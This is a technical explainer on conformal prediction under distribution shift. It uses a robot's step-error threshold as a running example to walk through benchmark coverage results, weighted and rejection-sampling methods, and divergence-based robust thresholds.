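| Turbofan | Remaining life of an engine | Compressor fault | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4× |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 | 2× |

In the first five data sets, the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. In the last two, the old and new inputs overlap widely, but the relation between input and outcome changes.

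Four of the twelve methods were conformal. The others were Bayesian models, an ensemble of neural networks, and models that predict quantiles or a whole distribution. The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, can decline to give an interval, so its results are not comparable with those of the other eleven. Lawal and colleagues repeated each test with five random seeds.

The next table shows six of the eleven, including those with the highest and lowest coverage under hard shift (75% and 40%). Coverage is averaged over the seven data sets.

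| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, absolute error | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |

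Split conformal prediction with the absolute error sets the robot's threshold. The prediction error exceeded this threshold about 4% of the time without shift, 11% under soft shift, and 52% under hard shift.

The Gaussian process, a model whose stated uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, kept more coverage because its intervals became very wide. When the conformal method used the Gaussian process to scale its intervals, they spanned on average 67% of the full range of outcomes under hard shift, compared with 22% for ordinary split conformal prediction. With one setting, the plain Gaussian process covered every new point in the naval data, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range.

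The eleven methods averaged 46% coverage where the inputs left the old range and 81% on the turbofan and air quality data. Across methods and data sets, coverage tended to fall more where the prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

Larger errors explain only part of the lost coverage. If normal errors grew by a factor of 5.6 and remained centred on zero, 95% intervals would still cover about 27%. On the energy data, where the median error grew by that factor, the tree-based methods covered only 2% to 4%. A tree-based model predicts the same value for every input beyond its training range. At 40% glazing, two such models still predicted the heating load they had learned at 25%, 22.8 kWh/m², while the observed average was 25.4. Nearly all their predictions were therefore too low, and a threshold learned where the predictions were accurate was too small to cover most of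 the errors.

### Subgroups and tuning in the benchmark

Under soft shift, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 percentage points below the mean for all but two of the twelve methods. The two exceptions, the conformal method scaled by a Gaussian process and the weighted method, both respond to the change in inputs. On the concrete, yacht and naval data, the groups are bands of the shift variable, so coverage would be lowest where the new conditions differ most from the old.

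Lawal and colleagues advise splitting by deployment unit because of a comparison they ran on the turbofan data between calibrating on whole engines and calibrating on randomly chosen rows. On unseen engines with the old type of fault, split conformal prediction had 96% coverage when calibrated on whole engines and 90% when calibrated on rows. In the group with the worst coverage, the figures were 90% and 78%. The row-based intervals were also narrower, so an engineer comparing the two would probably have preferred them.

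The gains from tuning on old data did not carry over to hard shift. Tuned settings gave better interval scores than the defaults in 59% of cases without shift and in 58% under soft shift, but in only 49% under hard shift. These percentages hide large changes in both directions. For the conformal method scaled by a Gaussian process, tuning the smoothness assumption lowered coverage from 100% to 54% on the naval data and raised it from 25% to 72% on the energy data. This assumption determines how the model behaves away from its training data, and a validation set drawn from the old conditions does not test that.

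The air quality data are the only real deployment over time in the benchmark. The four methods that Lawal and colleagues followed month by month covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from the calibration period. From December to March, the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% and conformalized quantile regression 86% to 93%. Coverage fell in the first weeks of winter and stayed low, so tests on the months before December did not show that it would fall.

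### What the benchmark cannot settle

The range of 40% to 75% under hard shift depends on which data sets were averaged. Five of the seven require extrapolation, where coverage was lowest, and a collection with more shifts like the change of season would have given higher average coverage. Each data set also has only one shift variable and one dividing line. The benchmark therefore shows that coverage can collapse, but not how often it does so in practice or how much shift a given model can tolerate.

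Studies in two other fields found drops of similar size. *KMM-CP* (2026) tested ordinary conformal prediction on molecules, with coverage targets from 50% to 90%. On a blood–brain barrier data set, the average gap between actual and target coverage rose from 3 percentage points on random splits to 46 on chemically different molecules. Most of this gap must be undercoverage, because even 100% coverage at every level would exceed the targets by only 30 points on average.

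*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied five kidney-disease models with a 90% coverage target to patients from a different source. Coverage was between 21% and 25%. Choosing one of the two diagnoses at random would have covered half the patients, which suggests that the two groups differ more fundamentally than they would under a moderate shift. The second group was only a demonstration sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

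The benchmark also does not establish which method is best under hard shift. No method had the best interval score on more than two of the seven data sets, and a test for consistent differences in rank found none (p = 0.63). With so few data sets, the test could easily miss a real difference.

A single correction factor fitted to new data might restore much of the ensemble's coverage, because its intervals were wider where its errors were larger, but not by enough. Lawal and colleagues did not test this. They also capped training at 3,000 examples and predicted one number at a time, so their results don't show how large networks that predict positions from camera images would behave. All their intervals targeted 95% coverage, so the benchmark did not test thresholds as strict as one in 1,000, where the scale example predicts the largest proportional increase.

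## Reweighting residuals when only the inputs shift

In the building with more wet ramps, the robot slides on any given ramp just as it did before. The residuals from the 1,000 calibration steps therefore still represent the errors on each kind of surface, but too few of them come from wet ramps. The engineers can correct this by giving the wet-ramp residuals more weight.

### The weighted quantile

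Each residual gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio w(x) of its input, which is how many times more frequent the input x is in deployment than in the calibration distribution. Ramp steps go from 3% to 30% of all steps, so each counts as 10. All other steps go from 97% to 70%, so each counts as 0.72. The estimated exceedance rate of a threshold q in the new building is then

(1/n) · [ sum of w(Xᵢ) over all residuals Rᵢ > q ]

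This estimate is right on average because multiplying an input's old frequency by its ratio gives its new frequency, and the errors at each input have not changed. For example, the roughly 30 ramp steps all have errors above 4 cm, and their weights add up to 300, which gives the expected rate of about 30% for the old threshold.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) turned this into an exact marginal guarantee. Suppose again that someone writes the n calibration steps and the new step on cards and shuffles them. Without a shift, each card is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the probability of the whole deck is the product of the old frequencies of all n + 1 cards, multiplied by the ratio w of the new card. The product of frequencies is the same whichever card is new, so each card's probability of being the new one is proportional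 to its ratio.

The threshold for a new input x is therefore the smallest q for which

sum of w(Xᵢ) over all Rᵢ ≤ q ≥ (1 − α) · [ w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) ]

The last term, w(x), is the weight of the new step. Its residual is unknown, so the formula treats it as infinitely large. If all ratios are 1, the condition reduces to the usual rank, ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The ratios need to be right only up to a constant factor, which cancels from both sides.

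### Ten residuals by hand

Suppose ramps make up 20% of the steps in the old building and 50% in the new one. The ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 on ramps and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 elsewhere. Dividing both by 0.625 gives weights of 4 and 1. The table lists ten invented residuals in order.

| Residual | Floor | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cm | dry | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 cm | dry | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 cm | dry | 1 | 3 |
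| 1.0 cm | dry | 1 | 4 |
| 1.2 cm | dry | 1 | 5 |
| 1.5 cm | dry | 1 | 6 |
| 1.9 cm | dry | 1 | 7 |
| 2.6 cm | ramp | 4 | 11 |
| 3.0 cm | dry | 1 | 12 |
| 5.0 cm | ramp | 4 | 16 |

If the new step is on dry floor, the total weight is 17. For a target exceedance rate of 30%, the running total has to reach 0.7 × 17 = 11.9, which it does at a threshold of 3.0 cm. If the new step is on a ramp, the total weight is 20, so the running total has to reach 0.7 × 20 = 14, and the threshold is 5.0 cm.

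| Target exceedance rate | Unweighted threshold | Weighted, new step on dry floor | Weighted, new step on a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 cm | 3.0 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 20% | 3.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 10% | 5.0 cm | 5.0 cm | infinite |

In the last row, the running total would have to reach 18 on a ramp, but the ten residuals weigh only 16 in total, so the threshold is infinite. Thresholds are higher on ramps only because the new step weighs more there. The formula would raise them in the same way even if the robot's errors on ramps were unusually small, so the guarantee is still about the average over all inputs.

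Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of airfoils. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and sampled test points from the rest using known weights to create the shift. The target coverage was 90%. The ordinary threshold covered 90.2% of test points on average without the shift and 82.2% with it. The weighted threshold covered 90.8% of the shifted points on average, but its coverage varied more from split to split than the ordinary threshold's did without the shift.

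### When reweighting does not work

The method assumes that the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, that the calibration distribution contains every kind of input found in deployment, and that the ratio is known.

Worn tyres violate the first assumption. If the inputs do not shift, all ratios are 1 and the weighted threshold equals the old one. If the inputs also shift, the weights correct only for the input shift.

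If the new building has carpet and the calibration data from the old one has none, the ratio on carpet is infinite, and so is the only correct threshold there. Inputs that are rare in the calibration data cause a milder version of this problem. If a type of floor goes from 0.1% of steps to 20%, its ratio is 200, and there is a 37% chance that the 1,000 calibration steps include no example of it.

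Engineers know the exact ratio mainly when they control how often each input occurs, for instance by changing the rule that picks the robot's commands. In most other cases they have to estimate the ratio, which reduces coverage somewhat.

### Effective sample size and infinite thresholds

Unequal weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use to explain the wider spread in their results, is the effective sample size:

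n_eff = [ w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) ]² / [ w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)² ]

The effective sample size equals n if all weights are the same, and k if k residuals share all the weight equally. For the robot in the wetter building, it is about 1,000²/3,505, or 285. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this reduction as a loss of reliability, because coverage varies more than it would with the same number of examples and no shift.

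For a target of 5%, only four ramp residuals lie above the weighted threshold in the wetter building, compared with 49 residuals above the ordinary threshold in the old building. A chance error on one or two ramp runs could therefore move the weighted threshold considerably.

The threshold becomes infinite when the new step alone holds more than a share α of the total weight:

w(x) > α/(1 − α) · [ w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) ]

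Without a shift, this condition means that a 5% target needs at least 19 residuals. With 1,000 residuals whose weights average 1, a new step gets an infinite threshold if its weight is above about 53. The effective sample size does not show this because it depends only on the calibration steps' weights, not the new step's.

### Keeping a random part of the calibration set

The weighted quantile gives only the marginal guarantee. In simulations from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), the weighted quantile's exceedance rate was above the target for roughly half of all calibration sets, as with the ordinary marginal rule.

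*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park et al., 2021) uses rejection sampling to obtain a calibration-conditional guarantee. The method needs an upper bound B on the ratio.

1. For each calibration example, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the example if the number is at most w(Xᵢ)/B.
2. Treat the kept examples as a new calibration set and apply the exact binomial rule to their residuals.

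An input occurs in the old data with its old frequency, and the method keeps it with probability w(x)/B, so it appears among the kept examples in proportion to its new frequency. The kept examples are therefore independent draws from the deployment distribution. On average, the method keeps n/B of the n examples.

For the robot, B is 10. The draw keeps all 30 or so ramp steps and about 70 of the 970 others. With about 100 residuals and α = δ = 0.05, the binomial rule usually sets the threshold at the second-largest residual. At the original 99% confidence, the threshold has to be the largest residual, 11 cm, and about one draw in ten keeps fewer than the 90 examples needed for any finite threshold.

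The threshold also depends on the random draw, even when the data are fixed. Pournaderi repeated the draw 300 times on the same 5,000 calibration examples, with a maximum ratio of 21 and a coverage target of 95%. The coverage of the resulting thresholds ranged from 93% to 99%. Engineers who repeat the draw until they get a low threshold lose the guarantee, so they should fix the random numbers in advance.

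### Adding a margin to the weighted quantile

Pournaderi's alternative keeps every calibration example and instead adds a safety margin to the weighted quantile. It drops the new step's own weight, so the engineers get one threshold for all inputs. The proof follows the same four steps as Duchi's for unweighted residuals. If the threshold leaves at most a share a of the total weight above it but has an exceedance rate of more than a + γ in deployment, at least a share 1 − a of the weight belongs to residuals below a fixed quantile q° of the deployment errors. This means that

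(1/n) · sum of w(Xᵢ)·[ 1{Rᵢ < q°} − (1 − a) ] ≥ 0

where 1{Rᵢ < q°} is 1 if the residual lies below q° and 0 otherwise. The terms are independent, they span a range of B, and their expected value is at most −γ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that their average is nevertheless zero or more:

P( exceedance rate > a + γ ) ≤ exp( −2nγ²/B² )

The margin is B times as wide as without weights, so it takes B² times as many residuals to make it equally narrow. Bernstein's inequality gives

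P( exceedance rate > a + γ ) ≤ exp( −nγ² / [ 2B·a(1 − a) + (8/3)Bγ ] )

Here the number of residuals needed grows only in proportion to B. For B = 4 and α = δ = 0.05, Pournaderi reports that Hoeffding's margin gives a finite threshold only with at least 9,600 residuals, and Bernstein's only with at least 1,100. Rejection sampling needs 59 kept examples, or about 236 calibration examples on average. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) gave an earlier bound, but it contained an unspecified constant, so engineers could not compute a threshold from it.

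### Why the largest ratio can overstate the cost

The maximum ratio B may apply to very few inputs. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of deployment, while everything else stays the same. The ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. Any bound that depends on B is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although 99% of deployment has hardly changed.

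The chance variation of the weighted quantile comes mainly from the weights of the residuals above the threshold. These exceedances make up only a share α of deployment. In the worst case, they all fall on the inputs with the largest ratios, so the relevant quantity is the average ratio over the share α of deployment where the ratio is largest. Call this average T. In the example, the worst 5% of deployment consists of the subgroup and about 4% of ordinary inputs, which gives

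T = (1.05% × 21 + 3.95% × 0.99) / 5% ≈ 5.2

Pournaderi proves a refined bound in which the variance term is

V = α²·E[w²] + (1 − 2α)·α·T

where E[w²] is the mean squared ratio in the calibration distribution. Without a shift, V equals the usual α(1 − α). For large n, the margin is about √(2V·ln(1/δ)/n). In the example, V is 0.24, compared with 1.0 if every exceedance could have a ratio of 21. At α = δ = 0.05, the refined formula gives a finite threshold from about 675 residuals, whereas it would take about 2,700 if only the maximum ratio were known.

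The robot gains much less from this result. Ramps make up 30% of steps in the new building, so the worst 5% of deployment consists entirely of ramp steps, and T equals the maximum of 10. The refined formula then needs about 1,240 residuals for a finite threshold. The engineers have 1,000, so they would have to use rejection sampling or collect more data.

The effective sample size corresponds to n/E[w²], and Pournaderi proves that no method of choosing a threshold can generally do better than that. It is too optimistic here, though, because the robot's large errors all occur on ramps, where the weights are also large. For large n, the variance of the exceedance rate is then V/n, so the standard deviation is about 2.1 percentage points with 1,000 residuals. About 100 independent residuals from the new building would give the same spread, far fewer than the 285 from the rule of thumb.

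The ratio T/B mainly determines which method gives the lower threshold. Rejection sampling discards data but can use the exact binomial calculation, while the weighted quantile uses all the data but needs a looser inequality. For small α and 95% confidence, the weighted quantile is better if T is below about 0.45B. Pournaderi's simulations are consistent with this, though they used an inequality by Bentkus that is slightly tighter than Bernstein's. With the rare subgroup and 5,000 residuals, bounds from the weighted quantile were 10% wider than without any margin, and those from rejection sampling were 18% wider. Under a smooth shift with a maximum ratio of 4, where T was close to B, 2,000 residuals gave bounds that were 13% wider with the weighted quantile and 10% wider with rejection sampling.

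### Clipping large ratios

Engineers can also cap the ratio at some level B′ below B. The weights then describe a slightly different distribution, in which the inputs most overrepresented in deployment are rarer than they will actually be. The exceedance rate can rise above the target α by at most the total variation distance between this distribution and the deployment distribution, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. Subtracting this distance from α beforehand restores the guarantee. The distance is never more than the average amount by which the ratio exceeds the cap in the calibration distribution.

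In Pournaderi's example, a cap at 1 reduces the maximum ratio from 21 to about 1, but the engineers have to aim for an exceedance rate of 4% instead of 5%. A cap at 5 lowers the target by 0.8 percentage points. The narrower range of ratios justifies the lower target when there are few residuals, but with many, the statistical margin is small anyway and the fixed loss from the cap matters more. For the weighted quantile, the best choice was a cap at 5 with 2,000 residuals, a cap at 10 with 5,000, and no cap with 20,000.

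Clipping helps only if the overrepresented inputs are a small part of deployment. If the robot's engineers lowered the cap from 10 to 9, the assumed share of ramp steps would fall from 30% to 27.8%. That alone would use up 2.2 of the 5 percentage points. At a cap of 5, the share would fall by 12.4 points, and no finite threshold could meet the target.

The cap must not depend on the calibration residuals. Pournaderi chooses it from the ratios alone, using inputs outside the calibration set, so a search over caps does not affect the guarantee.

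### Estimating the ratio

The usual way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). This requires unlabelled inputs from the new building, such as camera images, but no measured errors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, instead compare how far a robot trajectory lies from its nearest neighbours in the old and in the new data, then clip the resulting weights to a fixed range. Their formal result assumes the exact ratio, so it does not cover the estimated and clipped weights they use.

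Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès for the marginal guarantee. If ŵ is the estimated ratio, scaled to average 1 in the calibration distribution, the loss of coverage is at most

½ · E| ŵ(X) − w(X) |

Suppose the engineers estimate that 25% of steps in the new building will cross ramps, and the true share is 30%. Half the mean absolute error of the ratio is then 0.05, so the exceedance rate could be as high as 10% instead of 5%. The actual rate would be 6%, because a fifth of the ramp errors exceed the threshold they choose and 30% of the steps cross ramps.

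The same quantity limits the loss in the calibration-conditional guarantee, as long as the engineers estimate the ratio without using the calibration set. Pournaderi shows that only the part of the error related to residual size matters. For example, if the classifier overestimates how many corridors have blue walls, but wall colour is unrelated to wheel slip, the overestimate doesn't affect the threshold.

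He tested this with a logistic regression of the correct form, trained on 250 to 4,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution. The general formula allowed a coverage loss of 2 to 6 percentage points, but the actual discrepancy was at most 0.5 percentage points. A kernel density estimate in five dimensions had a similarly small discrepancy. However, its largest ratio was 36, when the true maximum was 4, which made the safety margin larger than the 10% target itself. An estimate that is accurate enough on average can therefore be useless for a guarantee because of a few extreme values.

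Pournaderi knew the true ratio in these simulations. Engineers do not, so they can neither compute the loss nor detect it from the calibration residuals. They can avoid it if they have lower and upper limits for the ratio at each input. Park and colleagues use such limits to choose a threshold high enough for every set of weights within them. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts this method to classifiers when class frequencies change, which is simpler because each class has only one weight. For the weighted quantile, Pournaderi gives residuals up to a candidate threshold their lowest possible weights and residuals above it their highest. If the limits are correct, the guarantee is exact, but the threshold may be higher than necessary.

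Even if the ratio is known, the refined bound needs more unlabelled inputs from the old conditions, because T and E[w²] are averages over that input distribution. In the rare-subgroup example, Pournaderi used half of each unlabelled sample to choose the settings and the other half to bound the averages. With 10,000 inputs, the second half contained only 2.5 members of the subgroup on average, and the resulting bounds were 29% wider than without a margin. This fell to 18% with 100,000 inputs, 13% with a million, and 10% if the averages were known exactly. Rejection sampling, which needs only B, gave bounds about 19% wider. With a maximum ratio of 4, 10,000 inputs were almost as good as knowing the averages exactly.

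B has to come from knowledge of the two distributions, because ratios larger than any in a sample may exist.

### The weighted method in the engineering benchmark

The twelfth method in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues was a weighted form of conformalized quantile regression. They estimated the ratio with a logistic regression on the old inputs and the unlabelled new ones. They counted an infinite threshold as an abstention and measured coverage only on the points that received a finite interval.

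The method was designed for the soft shift, and it worked there. On the six data sets whose soft shift followed a known formula, it covered 95% of the points it answered, and 92% in the worst group. The unweighted version covered 91%, and 83% in the worst group. But the weighted method often abstained on the small data sets. It abstained on 76% of points in the yacht data, where the effective sample size was 7, on 54% in the energy data, where it was 12, and on 26% in the concrete data, where it was 38. On the four data sets with an effective sample size above 120, it abstained on at most 1% of points.

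Lawal and colleagues checked whether errors in the estimated weights had caused these abstentions by repeating the soft-shift test on the six data sets with exact weights. The method abstained on 28% of points, compared with 26% with estimated weights, so better estimates of the weights would not have helped. The calibration sets, which held only a fifth of the training examples, were too small for the shift.

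Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of points on average.

| Data set | Abstained | Coverage of answered points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 97% | 67% | 60 |
| Energy | 100% | – | 47 |
| Power plant | 95% | 93% | 46 |
| Yacht | 100% | – | 10 |
| Naval | 100% | – | 86 |
| Turbofan | 37% | 97% | 367 |
| Air quality | 68% | 95% | 33 |

The first five data sets require extrapolation, so the true ratio is infinite and abstaining is the correct response everywhere. The method gave a few answers on the concrete and power plant data only because the logistic regression assigned finite ratios to inputs that the old data never contained. On the concrete data, this happened for about eight points per repetition, so the 67% is rough. The comparison with exact weights covered only the soft shift, so it does not show that estimation errors are harmless under extrapolation.

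The effective sample size did not predict abstention either. It was 86 on the naval data, where the method abstained on every point, and 38 on the concrete data under soft shift, where it answered most of them. Engineers who use a weighted threshold should therefore also check each new input's weight relative to the total.

The 67% coverage of the finite intervals on the concrete data would be consistent with a marginal guarantee of 95%. Infinite intervals always contain the true value, and they made up 97% of the total, so overall coverage was 97% plus two thirds of the remaining 3%, or about 99%. Even if every finite interval had missed, the guarantee would still have held. A planner that relies on the finite bounds therefore needs a separate measure of their coverage.

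On the turbofan and air quality data, where the shift is conditional, the answered points had good coverage, but the theory gives no reason to expect this. If the new turbofan fault had made the model's errors larger at the same sensor readings, the weights would have been the same and the intervals too narrow.

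## Raising the threshold for a shift of limited size

Sometimes the engineers cannot estimate the likelihood ratio and suspect that the floor itself has changed. No finite threshold holds under every possible shift, but they may be willing to assume that the new building differs from the old one by no more than a stated amount. They can then raise the threshold until it holds for every shift up to that size. How far they must raise it depends on how they measure the difference.

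### Three bounds on the new exceedance rate

Suppose old errors exceed the threshold at a rate of α. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is ε, no event's probability can change by more than ε, so

new rate ≤ α + ε

The second measure is the maximum likelihood ratio B, now taken over inputs and outcomes together. If no kind of example becomes more than B times as frequent, neither do the examples whose errors exceed the threshold:

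new rate ≤ Bα

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared change in frequency. With w for the likelihood ratio of an example and E for an average over the old distribution, it is χ² = E[(w − 1)²]. Let I be 1 if an error exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The exceedance rate changes by E[(w − 1)I], which equals E[(w − 1)(I − α)] because w − 1 averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of E[(w − 1)²] times the square root of E[(I − α)²]. The second average is the variance of I, α(1 − α), so

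new rate ≤ α + √( χ²α(1 − α) )

The effective sample size of weighted residuals is about n/(1 + χ²), so a χ² of 1 corresponds to losing half the data.

None of these bounds can be improved in general, as the building with more wet ramps shows. Ramp steps there rise from 3% to 30% of all steps, so ε = 0.27, B = 10 and χ² = 2.5. If errors exceed 4 cm on every ramp step and nowhere else, the share of steps with errors above 4 cm also rises from 3% to 30%, and all three bounds give exactly 30%.

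### The level the threshold has to meet

To keep the new rate at α, the engineers need a threshold that old errors exceed at some lower rate a. Solving each bound for this rate gives

- total variation: a = α − ε
- likelihood ratio: a = α/B
- chi-squared: a = [ 2α + χ² − √( χ²(χ² + 4α(1 − α)) ) ] / [ 2(1 + χ²) ]

| Assumed limit on the shift | A 5% rate can rise to | A 1% rate can rise to | Old rate needed for 5% | Old rate needed for 1% |
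|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ε = 0.02 | 7% | 3% | 3% | impossible |
| ε = 0.05 | 10% | 6% | impossible | impossible |
| B = 1.5 | 7.5% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 0.67% |
| B = 2 | 10% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| B = 10 | 50% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| χ² = 0.01 | 7.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.38% |
| χ² = 0.1 | 12% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.084% |
| χ² = 1 | 27% | 11% | 0.23% | 0.010% |

"Impossible" means that the threshold is infinite. If ε is at least α, the shift could cause arbitrarily large errors on a share α of all steps, and no finite threshold would exclude them. With a limit on B or χ², the exceedance rate required before the shift is always positive, but the calibration set may be too small to guarantee it. With 1,000 residuals and 99% confidence, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 0.46%, using the largest residual as the threshold. For a 5% target, the robot's engineers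 can therefore allow for an ε of up to 0.045, a B of up to 10.9 or a χ² of up to 0.45. For a 1% target, the limits are 0.0054, 2.2 and 0.0064.

The engineers find the threshold by applying the exact binomial rule at rate a instead of α. The confidence stays at 99%, because whenever the old rate is at most a, the new rate is at most α. For ε = 0.02, the rule leaves 17 of the 1,000 residuals above the threshold instead of 34, so the threshold rises from 4 cm to more than 5 cm. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a total-variation guarantee for a single calibration set, but with an additional loss of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The binomial rule avoids this loss, which for the robot would be 5.1 percentage points, more than the whole target.

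The three measures give very different thresholds for the same shift to the wetter building. With B = 10, the required rate is 0.5%, so the largest residual, 11 cm, just suffices as the threshold. With χ² = 2.5, the required rate is below 0.1%, which takes almost 4,800 residuals. With ε = 0.27, the threshold is infinite, because a shift of that size could also put 27% of steps on a surface where the robot slides arbitrarily far.

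### The general f-divergence construction

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, solved the problem for a family of measures called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(w) over the old distribution, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence above, and f(w) = w·ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

No calculation on the examples can increase an f-divergence. If the divergence between the old and new data is at most ρ, then so is the divergence between the old and new residuals, and even between the answers to the yes-or-no question of whether a residual exceeds the threshold. With old coverage β and new coverage z, this means

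β·f(z/β) + (1 − β)·f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ

The smallest z that satisfies this is the worst-case coverage, g(β). Coverage falls this low when all examples beyond the threshold become more frequent by one common factor and all others become less frequent by another. The engineers use repeated halving to find the β at which g(β) equals 1 − α, then set the threshold at that quantile of the old residuals. This β depends only on f, ρ and α, so the same calculation works for any model and any error distribution.

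For a KL divergence of 0.05 and a 5% target, the old rate must be at most 0.81%. A χ² of 0.1 describes about the same amount of shift when the shift is small, but it allows an old rate of up to 1.35%. The KL divergence grows more slowly than χ² when the ratio of new to old probability is large, so a limit on it allows more of the shift to fall on the largest errors.

Cauchois and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with f(w) = ½(w − 1)² but print the worst-case coverage β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)) as the result for f(w) = (w − 1)². The formula is correct for the version with ½. Engineers who use it with the other version will get a threshold that is higher than necessary, because of the extra factor of two under the square root.

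If the actual shift is larger than assumed, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose the engineers allow for a χ² of 0.1 but the true value is 0.2. They set their threshold for an old rate of 1.35%, so the new rate is at most 6.5% instead of 5%.

Actual shifts usually do less harm than the worst case of the same size. Cauchois and colleagues tested this on nine regression data sets by reweighting the test points along the direction in which the inputs varied most. With the threshold raised to allow for a shift of size ρ = 0.01, average coverage stayed above the 95% target on five data sets where the ordinary threshold had fallen short. The shifts on those five were all larger than ρ, with chi-squared divergences from 0.02 to 3.65.

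Researchers in robotics and control often use total variation, for which the worst-case coverage is β − ε, or zero if that is negative. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) use it in monitors that predict whether a system will violate a formal requirement, such as staying clear of a wall. Both assume a limit on the shift in whole trajectories, and the same limit then applies to the residuals of the trajectory predictor.

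### Many small changes and a few large ones

The measures so far compare how often each error occurs and ignore how far apart two errors are, so they poorly describe a shift that changes every error a little. If normally distributed errors grow by half, the total variation distance is 0.19, and both the maximum ratio and χ² are infinite. None of the three gives a finite threshold for a 5% target, although multiplying the old threshold by 1.5 would be enough.

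The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows both kinds of change. The assumption is that old residuals can be paired with new ones so that at most a share ε of the pairs differ by more than d. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) derive the threshold for this case in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, where they write ε for the distance d and ρ for the share. If a new error exceeds q, either its old counterpart exceeded q − d or the pair is among those that differ by more than d. The rate of new errors above q is therefore at most the rate of old errors above q − d, plus ε. To keep the new rate at or below α, the engineers take the threshold for an old rate of α − ε and add d.

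For example, suppose the shift increases errors by at most 0.5 cm, except on 1% of steps, where they can change by any amount. Before the shift, errors must then exceed the unadjusted threshold on 4% of steps, which leaves 25 of the robot's residuals above it. This threshold lies between 4 and 5 cm, so adding 0.5 cm puts the new threshold between 4.5 and 5.5 cm.

With d = 0, this is the total-variation threshold. With ε = 0, no error changes by more than d, which is a limit on the infinity-Wasserstein distance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies this limit to a calibration-conditional threshold, which only has to rise by d. If errors grow in proportion to their size, the engineers can apply the same limit to the logarithm of the residual. An allowance of ln 1.5 then multiplies the threshold by 1.5.

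The more common 1-Wasserstein distance limits the average change, m, instead of the largest. By Markov's inequality, at most a share m/d of the errors then change by more than d, so the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold applies with ε = m/d. This threshold can be high even when m is small. If the robot's errors change by 0.2 mm on average, choosing d = 1 cm gives ε = 0.02 and a threshold above 6 cm. An average of 0.2 mm allows a change of 1 cm on one step in fifty, and all of those steps could end up just beyond the threshold.

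Ramos and colleagues measure the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of coverage across calibration sets under a shift and the beta distribution that coverage follows without one. They prove that the average coverage changes by no more than this distance. Using the result requires knowing how the shift affects coverage, which is usually unknown.

A limit d on how far the data move takes more care to convert from examples to residuals than a limit on an f-divergence does. Aolaritei and colleagues show that if a change of one unit in the example can change the residual by up to k units, a limit of d for the examples becomes kd for the residuals. A small change in a camera image can change a neural network's prediction a lot, so k may be large, and it is often better to state d for the residuals directly.

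### Which measure suits which shift

Total variation suits a small share of steps about which nothing is known, such as a 2% chance that a step crosses a carpet absent from the calibration data, but it is of little use when the share could exceed α. A limit on the likelihood ratio suits known conditions that may become more common, such as ramps, but it can't cover the carpet, where the ratio is infinite. The chi-squared divergence has the same limitation, but it suits changes in frequency across many conditions when a few rare ones may have large ratios. A limit on the change in each error suits slow wear or a slight drift in a sensor. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance covers worn tyres together with an occasional patch of oil. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning for robots, gives both the f-divergence and the Lévy–Prokhorov corrections.

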